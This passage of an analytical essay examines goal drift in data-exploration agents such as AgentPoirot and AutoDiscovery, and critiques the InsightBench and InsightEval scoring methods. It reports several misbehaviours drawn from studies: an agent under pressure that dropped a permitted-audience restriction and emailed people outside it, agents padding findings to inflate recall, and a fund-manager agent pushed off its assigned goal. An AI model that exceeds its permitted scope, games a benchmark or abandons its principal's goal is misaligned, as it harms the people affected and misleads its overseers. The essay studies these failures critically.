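Suppose the hypothesis is "Network incidents take longer to resolve than hardware incidents", and the model outputs "true" 24 times out of 30 before the analysis. The method adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so the average prior belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If the model outputs "true" only 3 times out of 30 when given the results, the average across both rounds is 28/62, or 0.45. The program counts this finding as a surprise because the average has crossed 0.5. If the model had output "true" 12 times in the second round, the average would have been 37/62, or 0.60. Despite the clear fall, the program would not have counted the finding as a surprise, because the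 average would have stayed above 0.5.

AutoDiscovery looks for surprises with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree is a hypothesis, and each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one. The program repeats four steps:

1. It moves down the tree to a promising hypothesis.
2. The model writes a new hypothesis from the experiments and results on the path to that point.
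3. The program tests the new hypothesis and records whether the result was a surprise.
4. It updates the totals for every hypothesis on the path back to the root.

To decide which hypotheses are promising, the program gives each hypothesis H a value:

$$\frac{\text{surprises at or below } H}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}}$$

N is the number of visits, and C is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favors parts of the tree that have produced surprises, and the second favors parts that the program has rarely visited. For example, if a parent has 20 visits and C is 1, a hypothesis with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17, and one with no surprises in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73. The program therefore tries the second hypothesis next. AgentPoirot can't go back to a more promising earlier answer, because each of its branches continues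 from the latest one.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. With GPT-4o, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other search methods and came first on 17 datasets. One of those methods builds a single chain in which each hypothesis follows from the previous one, much like an AgentPoirot branch. Every method that searched a tree found more surprises than this one. The choice of tree search seems to matter less with better models. With o4-mini, a simpler version that always built on the highest-scoring hypothesis did equally well.

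To check whether people shared the model's surprise, the researchers also had three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field rate each hypothesis. The findings surprised them 67% of the time when Bayesian surprise guided the search. When the program instead guided the search by asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21% respectively. This suggests that comparing a model's beliefs before and after it sees the evidence is a much better way to find results that surprise people than asking for its opinion.

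The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they qualified by their degrees rather than by their knowledge of the dataset's subject. Raters most familiar with the subject found 62% of the findings surprising, compared with 66% for those with medium familiarity and 64% for those with low familiarity. An ordinary average of these three groups can't be 67%, so it is safer to say that a little under two-thirds of the findings surprised the raters.

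A search for surprises could also reward mistakes, since faulty code often produces unexpected results. The researchers checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged that about 98% of the analyses faithfully followed the plan. They did not report a separate figure for the surprising hypotheses, where errors would be most likely.

A February 2026 revision changes the measure and the search. The reward now depends on how far the average belief moves, and smaller shifts earn partial credit instead of none. The original search rule tended to produce wide, shallow trees, so the new one lets the program explore promising branches more deeply.

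Searching by surprise ignores relevance to the user's goal, as the Explorer Agent's ranking by surprise did. If the model already expects hardware to be the largest help-desk category, confirming it earns no reward, even though the manager asked about it. The human ratings also suggest that surprising findings are no more useful than others. Raters scored the usefulness of findings from all four searches between 0.78 and 0.80 out of 1, and Bayesian surprise scored 0.79.

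## How exploration is scored, and what the scores miss

InsightBench, the source of the best-known scores for AgentPoirot, compares the agent's findings with a list that annotators wrote in advance. It doesn't grade the agent's questions, so a high score doesn't show that they served the user's goal.

### What InsightBench contains

Sahu and colleagues made 100 tables of 500 rows each, modeled on the records that companies keep in ServiceNow's software, such as incidents, expenses and hardware. The rows are synthetic, which allowed the annotators to plant findings in them. In one incident table, for example, the time to resolve an incident follows the formula

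$$\text{time to resolution} = 1 + \text{slope} \times (\text{date opened} - \text{first date in the data})$$

When the slope is positive, incidents that open later take longer to resolve. The other columns contain random values or text written by a language model.

Each table comes with a written goal and a notebook in which an annotator works toward that goal through a series of questions, each building on the one before. The notebook includes the code and insight for each question. The 100 notebooks contain 475 gold insights, just under five per table.

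The agent works without the notebook. Afterward, an LLM judge (Llama 3 70B in the original study) compares the agent's insights with the gold insights, one pair at a time, and rates their closeness from 1 to 10. The judge's prompt contains only the two texts, not the data or the goal, so the judge can't check whether the agent's insight is true or relevant.

One gold insight, for example, is that only hardware incidents increased. AgentPoirot found that hardware incidents increased the most, by 32. Pandas Agent, a simpler agent that Sahu and colleagues tested for comparison, found that hardware had the most incidents, 314. Only AgentPoirot's finding covers change over time, and Sahu and colleagues present it as the closer match to the gold insight.

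### Why the main score measures recall

The insight-level score takes the best match for each gold insight and averages the results. If T is the set of gold insights, A the set of the agent's insights, and M(t, a) the judge's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{insight-level score} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_{a \in A} M(t,a)$$

The paper prints "argmax" where this formula has "max". That must be a slip, because argmax would return the best-matching insight, and the score uses that insight's rating.

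Suppose the help-desk table has three gold insights (all invented):

| Gold insight | Agent's closest insight | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware has far more incidents than any other category | Hardware accounts for 290 of the 500 incidents | 0.8 |
| Only hardware incidents rose during the year | Hardware incidents peaked in December | 0.6 |
| One member of staff received most of the extra hardware incidents | One member of staff resolves incidents more slowly than the rest | 0.1 |

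The score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.5. If the agent also reported ten insights about how quickly each member of staff works, which the manager didn't ask about, the score couldn't fall, because adding items to a set never lowers its maximum. The score therefore measures recall, meaning how much of the gold list the agent recovered, whatever else it reported.

The extra insights may even raise the score by luck. If the judge rates an unrelated insight 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.3 otherwise, the chance that at least one of ten such insights gets 0.3 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The third match would then rise to 0.3 and the score to 0.57.

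Drift can lower the score indirectly, because every off-goal question uses up a step. But AgentPoirot asks fifteen questions per table, and the average table has fewer than five gold insights. Even if each question could recover only one insight, about ten could be off-goal without lowering the score. A low score doesn't prove drift either, because faulty code can also make an agent miss a gold insight.

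In early experiments for *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do research for companies, several agents reached nearly 100% recall by extracting entire documents. DRBench now limits agents to five more insights than the gold list contains. This discourages padding but, according to the paper, also makes it harder to reward genuine new findings.

### What the summary-level score adds

InsightBench's second score comes from a single comparison between the agent's final summary and the annotators' summary. Drift can lower this score because AgentPoirot's summary has room for only three insights, and an off-goal insight takes the place of a relevant one.

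However, at this step the model keeps only the findings that fit the goal, so it can leave out a whole branch of exploration that drifted and still score well.

A score based only on final results can miss drift that happens along the way, as an experiment with another kind of agent shows. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent searched a contact list and emailed people from it, under pressure to widen the audience. In all fifteen runs, at least one search dropped a restriction that the agent was supposed to keep, but the agent contacted people outside the permitted group in only two. An evaluator who looked only at completed actions would have missed the problem in the other thirteen runs.

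AgentPoirot with GPT-4o scored 0.60 for its insights and 0.44 for its summaries, while Pandas Agent scored 0.54 and 0.40. Each gold insight is scored on the best of many attempted matches, whereas a summary is scored on only one, so the lower summary scores don't necessarily mean that the agents chose the wrong insights to summarize.

### Whether the judge works

Sahu and colleagues checked the Llama judge against G-Eval, an established method that uses a GPT model to grade text. On the first ten datasets, the two gave similar scores and ranked the agents in much the same order. This doesn't show that either model's scores match people's judgments.

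Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had much more trouble with the judge. In *DataSTORM*, which introduces a rival agent, they report that Llama 3 nearly always gave 7 out of 10, even when the insights clearly didn't match. The judge's prompt ends with a sample response containing the rating 7, and the model apparently copied it. A judge that always gave a 7 would score every agent 0.70.

The original scores can't have come from a judge that behaved this way, because AgentPoirot's averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.60. Sahu and colleagues also report individual ratings of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.11. A prompt that asks for whole numbers from 1 to 10 wouldn't normally produce these, so the original scoring procedure probably differed from the published prompt. Anyone who reuses the prompt should first check that it gives low ratings to insights that obviously don't match.

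Liu and colleagues replaced the original judge with two others, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. AgentPoirot running on GPT-5 scored 47.1% with GPT-4o as the judge and 49.9% with Qwen3-30B, well below the 60% it had scored under the original judge when running on the older GPT-4o. The judges probably differ in strictness, since GPT-5 is unlikely to be that much worse than GPT-4o at exploring data. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge.

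Hasegawa and colleagues, who adopted InsightBench's scoring method for their own benchmark, report that their evaluator agreed with human perception. How well LLM judges perform may depend on the type of insight. In *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, a review of systems and benchmarks for analyzing tables, Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026) cite two studies. One found LLM judges highly accurate on simple descriptive findings. In the other, they agreed with experts only 67% of the time on more complex findings. If this pattern holds generally, LLM judges are least reliable on the complex insights that good follow-up questions should produce.

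### Errors in the gold insights

Even a perfect judge would give misleading scores if the gold insights were wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 20 gold insights whose best match scored only 0.5, and attributed nine of these misses (45%) to annotation errors. Some gold insights mentioned printers that did not appear in the data, and others called cities such as Tokyo and London "high-retention" without evidence. The other eleven misses were real failures to explore a relevant direction, and about half involved trends over time.

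An agent can lose points on InsightBench for failing to find an insight that isn't in the data. The sample included only 20 poorly matched insights, so the true share of annotation errors among such misses could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds. The sample is also weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because annotation errors are likely to be more common among poorly matched insights.

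*InsightEval*, published in November 2025, found similar problems in a sample of 50 items from InsightBench. Some questions referred to columns that the table didn't have, and some items lacked a goal or a table. One gold insight was that there was too little data on cost-reduction goals, even though the table contained that category. Other gold insights repeated each other, such as two about printer faults in the first dataset.

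*InsightEval* also objects to vague goals. One of its examples, the goal on which the help-desk case is modeled, is about imbalance across categories but doesn't specify a measure or a period. The objection is fair for a test, since an agent may reasonably interpret such a goal differently from the annotator. But managers write goals like this, and we would learn less from a benchmark without them about how agents handle ordinary requests.

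### InsightEval's repairs

*InsightEval* keeps InsightBench's format of 100 cases but rewrites the goals and expands the gold lists. The model o3-mini proposed a more specific goal for each table, and people checked it. Each table has ten questions and ten gold insights, for 1,000 insights in all. InsightBench had four types of insight: descriptive, diagnostic (why something happened), predictive and prescriptive (what to do about it). *InsightEval* adds evaluative questions about data quality and exploratory questions about hidden patterns, and every table has at least one question of each type.

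The new goals are clearer, but some reveal much of the answer. One goal is to use the caller and opening-date columns to find any caller whose incidents are steadily rising, and the main gold insight is that incidents are rising for one caller, David Loo. Gomm and colleagues criticize benchmarks in general for using column names that a real user wouldn't know. A goal this specific also leaves little room for drift, so an agent that doesn't drift here might still do so when given a vaguer goal.

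The repaired gold lists still have errors. The gold insights for one table include both the claim that David Loo raised significantly more incidents than other callers and the contradictory claim that every caller raised 125. For another table, at least five of the ten gold insights repeat that one IT manager has far more staff than the other, 76 against 25.

*InsightEval* keeps recall as one of its measures and adds precision, which works in the opposite direction. It finds the closest gold insight to each of the agent's insights and averages those ratings. In the help-desk example, the three original insights have an average of 0.5. If each of the ten added insights has a best match of 0.1, precision falls to (1.5 + 1.0) / 13 = 0.19. The F1 score, which combines the two, falls from 0.5 to

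$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.19}{0.5 + 0.19} \approx 0.28$$

Precision penalizes padding, which does not lower recall. But precision measures how closely findings match the annotators' gold list, not how relevant they are to the user's goal. A true, relevant finding that no annotator thought of lowers precision just as an irrelevant one does.

Repetition, however, can raise precision. For the table about IT managers, at least seven of AgentPoirot's twelve insights repeated the difference in staff numbers. Each repeat could match a gold insight and count toward precision. The same finding also matched several gold insights, which counted toward recall.

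*InsightEval* tested several agents, with two other models as judges. Its main results were:

| Agent and model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoirot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.552 | 0.626 | 0.587 |
| AgentPoirot, GPT-4o | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| AgentPoirot, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.521 |
| DeepResearchAgent, GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.511 |
| Pandas Agent, GPT-4o | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.505 |

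GPT-4o without an agent, given a written description of the table, had an F1 score of only 0.345. Every agent had higher precision than recall. *InsightEval* interprets this as a lack of breadth, with agents reporting what they are confident about and repeating themselves. The IT example fits this interpretation, though repetition in the gold lists affects both precision and recall.

The paper also argues that F1 is better than recall because its scores were closer to those that ten human experts gave on a sample of 30 items. But F1 was higher than recall for every agent, so it would also be closer if the experts tended to score generously. A better test would be whether F1 ranks the agents in the same order as the experts do.

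Finally, *InsightEval* tries to give credit for findings missing from the gold list. Three models review each unmatched insight, with the goal and schema in their prompts, and an insight counts as new if at least two judge it correct. The "novelty" score is

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{\text{matched insights} + \text{accepted new insights}}{\text{all insights}}$$

The score's name is misleading because the score also counts matched insights. AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 76.2%, but its averages by category and difficulty suggest that new findings contributed only about four percentage points. This review comes closer than precision does to checking insights against the goal, but it covers only unmatched insights and judges whether they are correct.

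### What a direct measure of drift would need

Gomm and colleagues conclude that benchmarks mostly check whether an answer is valid, not how well it serves the person who wanted it. To measure drift, an evaluator has to judge how well every question the agent asks serves that person, including questions whose answers never reach the report. The evaluator also needs to know how deep in its branch each question came, because drift is a change over the course of the exploration.

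The judgment must compare each question with the original goal. A comparison with the previous question can miss drift completely. These invented scores are for the help-desk branch that ends with one employee's performance:

| Depth | Question | Relevance to the goal | Relevance to the previous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many incidents fall in each category? | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | Has the monthly number of hardware incidents risen? | 0.9 | 0.8 |
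| 3 | Who handles most of the hardware incidents? | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Has that person become slower during the year? | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Which of that person's incidents took longest? | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If r(q, G) is the relevance of question q to goal G, and Q_d is the set of questions at depth d, the average relevance at that depth is

$$R_d = \frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{q \in Q_d} r(q,G)$$

Drift by depth d is then R₁ − R_d. Subtracting from R₁ separates drift from a different fault, where the agent misunderstands the goal from the start and even its root questions are irrelevant. Redundancy needs a separate check, since an exact repeat of a relevant question would score as highly as the original.

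A brief literature search found no study that reports such a measure for data exploration. The closest is a measure of "query drift" that Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, apply to agents that research questions on the web. They turn the first and last search queries into embeddings, v₁ and v_m, and calculate

$$\text{query drift} = 1 - \cos(v_1, v_m)$$

The score rises as the first and last queries differ more in meaning. Wen and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure distance from what the user originally needed. An agent that moves from a broad first question to a precise and useful last one could score high, while one that starts on an irrelevant subject and stays there could score close to zero.

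The parts of a better measure already exist. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) includes a prompt that has GPT-4o rank a search agent's possible next steps against the original question. To measure drift, the judge would have to rate each question on a fixed scale, because a ranking, like Nomad's scores, only compares questions within a batch.

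The medical agent built by Zhu and colleagues already scores its candidates, so its logs could provide an average score at each depth. But the agent would be scoring its own output, and the score may mix how well a follow-up question fits the goal with how much it differs from the root question, since it must do both.

Studies of other kinds of agents already report when drift occurs within a session or task. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift in 455 of 4,338 labeled turns by a voice assistant for older adults. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) plots several kinds of drift separately for agents that use software tools. Collecting too much data peaked in the early to middle part of a task, whereas drift in the choice of tools peaked near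 the end. Averaging all kinds of drift together would have hidden this difference, so a study of data exploration should also record how each question drifted from the user's goal, for example by changing the subject or by pursuing one person.

The measurement would be manageable on InsightBench. With its default settings, AgentPoirot generates 1,500 questions across the 100 tables, 300 at each of the five depths. A model could rate them all, and people could check a sample. Each round has four candidates, so rating the rejected ones too would add 3,600 judgments, but it would show whether drift begins when the model writes the candidates or when it chooses among them.

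## How a chain of sensible questions can leave the user's goal

Every prompt that AgentPoirot uses contains the user's goal, even the prompts for writing code and for turning a plot into a sentence. Forgetting the goal, which is often why people wander off a task, therefore can't fully explain why the agent's questions drift.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can drift without forgetting its goal. A temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, while each step may still look reasonable. In the paper's example, a search agent has to identify an actress before it can answer the rest of a question. Its first search finds her, but it then runs three more searches on the same film, even though the overall goal was available to it throughout.

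That agent got stuck on one subject, but an agent exploring data is more likely to move from subject to subject, because each answer it follows up gives it a new subgoal.

### The last answer sets the subject

Within a run, only the latest question and answer change in AgentPoirot's follow-up prompt. At temperature 0, the output depends almost entirely on the prompt, so any new candidate questions must come from the latest question and answer. The goal can still keep some questions off the list.

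The goal also doesn't record which parts the agent has already covered. After the help-desk agent finds that hardware dominates and that hardware incidents rose, the manager's instruction still reads "Find imbalances in how incidents are spread across categories." A human analyst would turn to the parts of the goal that remained, but the model is given one answer, and the most obvious gap is whatever that answer leaves unexplained.

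The selection step can correct this only if at least one candidate still serves the goal. As a rough illustration, suppose each of four candidates independently has the same chance of serving it. If that chance is 80%, all four miss the goal in about one list in 600. At 50%, this happens in one list in 16, and at 20%, in about two lists in five. Real candidates come from the same answer, so they probably tend to miss together, which makes it more likely that all four miss. A selector that works well early in a branch can therefore fail later, even if it chooses just as well, because no candidate serves the goal.

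### What competes with relevance

The selection prompt's rule against similar questions can lead a branch away from the user's goal. This becomes more likely as the branch gets longer, because the list of previous questions grows and most of the early ones were about the goal.

Sahu and colleagues restricted AgentPoirot to one type of follow-up question, such as descriptive ones, and ran it with Llama 3 70B. Its insight-level score hardly changed, from 0.52 to 0.51, while its summary-level score fell from 0.33 to 0.28. They concluded that diverse questions help. But the restricted prompt still included the instruction to "explore diverse aspects of the data", so the test doesn't show whether that instruction leads the model to ask questions that stray from the user's goal.

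A vague goal makes it easier for the model to choose irrelevant questions. Yang, Barrett and colleagues point out that an analytical question can be ambiguous in several ways at once: whether it calls for exploration or a test, what its terms mean, and which of many valid directions to take. The help-desk goal has at least the last two problems. An "imbalance" could be in the number of incidents, the hours staff spend on them, or the number of staff who handle them. A model can move from one reading to the next over several rounds without asking any question that clearly breaks the manager's instruction. *InsightEval* also warns that overly generic goals often lead to unfocused insights, though it bases this on reading a sample of benchmark items, not on an experiment that varied the goal.

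Striking findings can also lead an agent away from the user's goal. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) introduce their agent of the same name, which analyzes scientific datasets and reads related papers. They warn that it "often goes down rabbit holes" and pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. In their experience, longer runs make this more likely. They give no figures, but developers have little reason to exaggerate a fault in their own product.

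Some striking findings are also due to chance. If the help-desk agent tests whether each of the eight staff members is unusually slow, using the common 5% threshold, at least one of them may look unusual even when none is. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The request for anomalies in the follow-up prompt then gives the model a reason to ask more about that person.

One experiment suggests that a model can be drawn to something because it is usually useful, even when it doesn't help with the current task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model moved through a simple grid toward a destination. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the key had no function, it still picked it up in 17% of runs. An abnormally high average might similarly draw an agent away from the user's goal,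 because such averages are usually worth investigating. This is only an analogy, because choosing an object on a grid has little in common with choosing a question.

### From hardware incidents to one person's holiday dates

The following branch shows these pressures acting together. Like the rest of the help-desk example, it is invented. Dana is one of the eight support staff. The last column gives another candidate from the same round that would have kept the branch close to the manager's goal or brought it closer.

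| Round | Question the agent pursues | Answer | Better candidate on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | How many incidents fall in each category? | Hardware accounts for 290 of the 500 | – |
| 1 | Has the monthly number of hardware incidents risen over the year? | Yes, from 12 in January to 36 in December | None needed |
| 2 | Which assigned agent handles the most hardware incidents? | Dana, with 170 of the 290 | In which month did hardware first make up more than half of all incidents? |
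| 3 | Has Dana's average time to resolution risen during the year? | Yes, with a peak of 140 hours in August | What share of each staff member's incidents is hardware? |
| 4 | What is the longest period in August in which Dana received no new incidents? | 5 to 23 August | None available |

Each question follows sensibly from the one before. If hardware incidents have tripled, it makes sense to ask who handles them. If Dana handles most of them, the extra work might have slowed Dana down. If the slowdown peaks in August, a holiday is a good guess, because incidents that arrived just before it would have waited until Dana came back. The branch ends with the finding that Dana was apparently away from 5 to 23 August, which is an inference because the table records when incidents arrived but not when staff were on leave.

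The branch begins to drift from the user's goal with the question in round 2, although it's hard to call that question a mistake. A manager usually assigns an incident after someone has reported it, so the choice of staff can't explain why people reported more hardware problems. But if staff also decide which category an incident belongs to, it could still explain the imbalance, because Dana might be filing doubtful cases under hardware. The better candidate in round 3 would have begun to check this while still asking about Dana.

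By round 4 the selector can't return to the user's goal, because it has to choose from four questions that are all about Dana or August. The model wrote them from a prompt containing the answer about Dana's slow August, and neither that answer nor the question before it mentions categories.

The damage is limited because AgentPoirot's other two branches start from their own root questions. With default settings, a branch can drift for at most four questions before it ends. An agent that follows one long chain has no other branches and can drift for longer.

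### How small turns add up

A toy model shows how quickly a branch could leave its starting point even when consecutive questions are very similar. In the model, each question is an arrow whose direction represents its meaning, as in a text embedding. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each follow-up question turns 25 degrees away from the last one, so that neighboring questions have a similarity of 0.906.

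If the turns are independent and favor no particular direction, the sideways parts cancel out on average. What remains is the same fraction of the previous similarity at each step, so the expected similarity between the root question and the nth follow-up is

$$S_n = (\cos 25^\circ)^n$$

This is about 0.67 after four follow-ups and 0.46 after eight. Nothing unusual happens at any single step.

The total drift depends heavily on whether the turns are independent. If every turn went in the same direction, four of them would add up to 100 degrees, and the similarity to the root would be slightly below zero. The invented Dana branch is closer to this case than to random turns, because each question after it reaches Dana moves further into Dana's affairs.

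Selection that takes the goal into account changes the result by making some turns lean back. Let m describe the direction of a turn: 1 means straight back toward the goal, 0 means sideways and −1 means directly away. If the root question points exactly at the goal, the similarity to the goal changes at each step as follows:

$$S_{n+1} = S_n\cos 25^\circ + m\,\sin 25^\circ\sqrt{1-S_n^2}$$

With m = 0 this is the same steady decline as before. With m = 0.2, a fairly weak lean, the decline slows and then stops:

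| Follow-ups after the root question | Similarity with m = 0 | Similarity with m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.67 |

So in this model, a small but consistent preference for more relevant questions is enough to keep a branch near the goal, even if the selector doesn't always choose the most relevant one. But the selector can choose only from the candidates it has. If all four turn away from the goal, even the best has a negative m, and similarity falls faster than it would with random turns.

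The 25-degree figure is an assumption, and the table is not a forecast for AgentPoirot. Real questions about the same dataset share column names, so their similarity would rarely fall to zero. Similar wording can also hide a change of purpose, as when a question about hardware incidents becomes a question about the person who handles them.

Some evidence from conversations suggests that drift levels off in practice. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models with GPT-4.1 over the course of a conversation and found that the gap between their outputs settled around a stable level instead of growing. Reminders of the goal narrowed the gap but didn't close it. AgentPoirot already gets a reminder at every step, so any drift it shows occurs despite reminders. The comparison with AgentPoirot is loose, because the study measured distance from another model's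 behavior rather than from the goal.

### What happens when the goal is vague

AgentPoirot's scores with GPT-4o fell when Sahu and colleagues replaced the specific goals with a general request for interesting insights, and so did its scores with the other three models they tested:

| Model | Insight score: specific goal | Insight score: vague goal | Summary score: specific goal | Summary score: vague goal |
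|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Changing the goal affected the insight score more than changing the model or agent. GPT-4o with a vague goal scored lower than the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo with a specific one. It also scored lower than the simpler Pandas Agent, which got 0.54 using GPT-4o and the specific goals. The drop in GPT-4o's summary score is less certain, because its vague-goal scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs, about as large as the drop. But the summary scores of all four models fell with vague goals.

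These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might do more with a vague request. For example, given a table of incidents with a lopsided category column, it might investigate the imbalance without being asked.

A larger problem is that the test can't separate drift from other effects. Part of the drop may occur only because the annotators chose the gold insights with the specific goal in mind. And an agent that never received the specific goal can't drift from it. Its root questions may have been about something else from the start, which would lower the score even if every follow-up question stayed on the topic of its root question.

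The test would be more informative if the vague goal replaced the specific one only in the follow-up and selection prompts, leaving the root-question prompt unchanged. Each branch would then start with the same question as in a normal run, and any extra loss of relevance in later questions would show how much repeating the specific goal helps keep them relevant.

### Findings that miss by one step

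Sahu and colleagues also print findings from Pandas Agent and AgentPoirot side by side, and remark that Pandas Agent's are often "related but slightly off-topic". Both agents used GPT-4o. These three comparisons are typical:

| Gold insight | Pandas Agent | AgentPoirot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve incidents is increasing | The network group takes longest, about 1,074 hours on average | The average rose from 113 hours in January 2023 to 3,151 in June 2024 |
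| The finance department's goals are spread evenly across priority levels | In finance, a goal's owner has no significant correlation with its completion time | Finance has 58 low, 52 medium, 52 high and 51 critical goals |
| The IT department has more critical and high-priority goals than other departments | Marketing has the most goals, followed by HR, IT and finance | IT has 56 high and 54 critical goals, against 10 low and 9 medium |

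Each of Pandas Agent's findings keeps part of the gold insight and replaces or drops the rest. The first keeps resolution time but compares groups instead of months. The second keeps the finance department but switches from priority to ownership. The third still compares departments but drops the priority levels. A single step of drift would look much like this, and a few such steps in a row could replace the original question entirely.

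These examples don't prove that the agent drifted, though. They come from runs with the specific goals, and the paper doesn't show when each finding appeared in a run, so Pandas Agent may have asked these questions at the start. Sahu and colleagues also chose the examples to show their own agent's strengths.

One of AgentPoirot's findings in the same comparison is less focused than the rest. The gold insight was that Fred Luddy takes much longer to resolve incidents than his colleagues do. AgentPoirot reported that Howard Johnson's absence affects everyone else's workload, and cited Luddy's slow times as evidence. The example of an agent that ends up discussing who was away is therefore realistic.

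### Telling drift from discovery

Whether a question about absence is off-topic depends on the user's goal, so the question alone doesn't show whether an agent has drifted. ServiceNow advertises that AgentPoirot can explore whether low use of paid time off is associated with burnout in engineering teams. InsightBench has a gold insight about how colleagues' leave affects the incidents that two other staff members receive. A manager with either concern would find it useful to learn that Dana was away for three weeks.

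Some departures from the user's goal are discoveries the user would welcome. Tukey valued exploration because it can turn up what nobody expected, and an agent that never left the literal goal would lose that chance. The best examples from data exploration come from Kosmos. Rodriques and Hinks describe a run with the broad objective of understanding why some neurons become vulnerable with age. Kosmos found that, in older mice, flippase genes are less active in certain neurons that are among the first to show signs of Alzheimer's disease. That change might cause immune cells to attack those neurons. The team then found a matching decrease in separate data from people with the disease.

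Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) also report in *Kosmos*, the technical report on the same system, that the scientists who tried it counted more valuable findings as runs grew longer, up to the 20 cycles tested. This is consistent with the warning about rabbit holes, because a longer run can produce both more good findings and more useless ones. A user who reads only the good ones may think the longer run worthwhile.

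The Kosmos discoveries support leaving the user's goal less than they first appear to. The finding about vulnerable neurons was within Kosmos's objective, which was also about vulnerable neurons. It shows that a broad goal can lead to useful discoveries, but the help-desk manager gave a narrower goal, and the agent left it. Kosmos was also least reliable when interpreting its results, which an agent has to do to argue that an unexpected finding matters. Evaluators judged 85.5% of its statements from data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined evidence into an interpretation.

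*When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside check of three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology, found mixed results. A hypothesis that singled out the gene CDO1 held up under statistical testing, but a proposed set of 12 genes had a modest effect that missed the paper's threshold for a discovery. The paper recommends comparing such findings with a null model, a version of the data in which the claimed effect is absent. For the help desk, a program could shuffle the staff names among the incidents a thousand times and count how often anyone looks as slow as Dana did in August. If this happens often, the August peak needs no explanation, and there is no reason to ask the holiday question.

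A null model can show that a finding is probably real, but not that the user would care about it. Yang, Barrett and colleagues decide which interpretations of a request an analyst should see by asking, "would this choice make a difference?" An agent can use the same test to check for drift. Before pursuing a candidate question, it can consider the plausible answers and ask whether they would lead to different conclusions about the user's goal.

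The holiday question fails because, whether Dana was away for three weeks or not at all, hardware still has 290 of the 500 incidents and the reason for the rise is no clearer. The question about each person's share of hardware incidents passes. If hardware makes up most of Dana's incidents and few of anyone else's, the imbalance might come partly from how Dana labels them, and the manager would need to check the labels before buying new equipment. Both questions concern individual staff, so a rule against such questions would have blocked the useful one too.

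Applied strictly, this test would also reject real discoveries. Suppose the agent notices that 200 incidents took exactly 24 hours to resolve. That may have nothing to do with categories, but it suggests that the software closes incidents automatically after a day, which the manager would almost certainly want to know. The agent could report the finding in a sentence, mark it as outside the goal, and let the manager decide whether to pursue it. The manager is better placed to judge because, as *InsightEval* acknowledges, the value of an insight varies between users and contexts.

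The test depends on an honest account of what an answer would change, but a language model can nearly always write a plausible one. For example, it could write that Dana's absence caused a backlog, which led people to report the same broken laptops twice and so inflated the hardware count. This is plausible, but it is a reason to look for duplicate hardware incidents, which is a question about the imbalance. The exact dates of the holiday would still make no difference.

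## What experiments on other agents show about goal drift

The branch that ends with Dana's holiday is an invented example, and there seem to be no published measurements of drift in agents that explore data. Researchers have measured drift in agents that trade stocks and search the web. Those tasks differ enough from data exploration that a result applies only if the cause of the drift is also present when an agent chooses its own questions.

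### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage the portfolio of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the model's context, gave the agent one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received a budget, read growth forecasts and bought or sold stocks. The fastest-growing companies were also heavy polluters, so the agent couldn't serve both goals.

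Over 30 quarters, the agent also received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that low returns were hurting its retirees. None of these messages instructed the agent to change its goal. If the agent began to drift, it received articles praising the new direction.

Every purchase served one goal or the other, so Arike and colleagues could calculate drift from the money:

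$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

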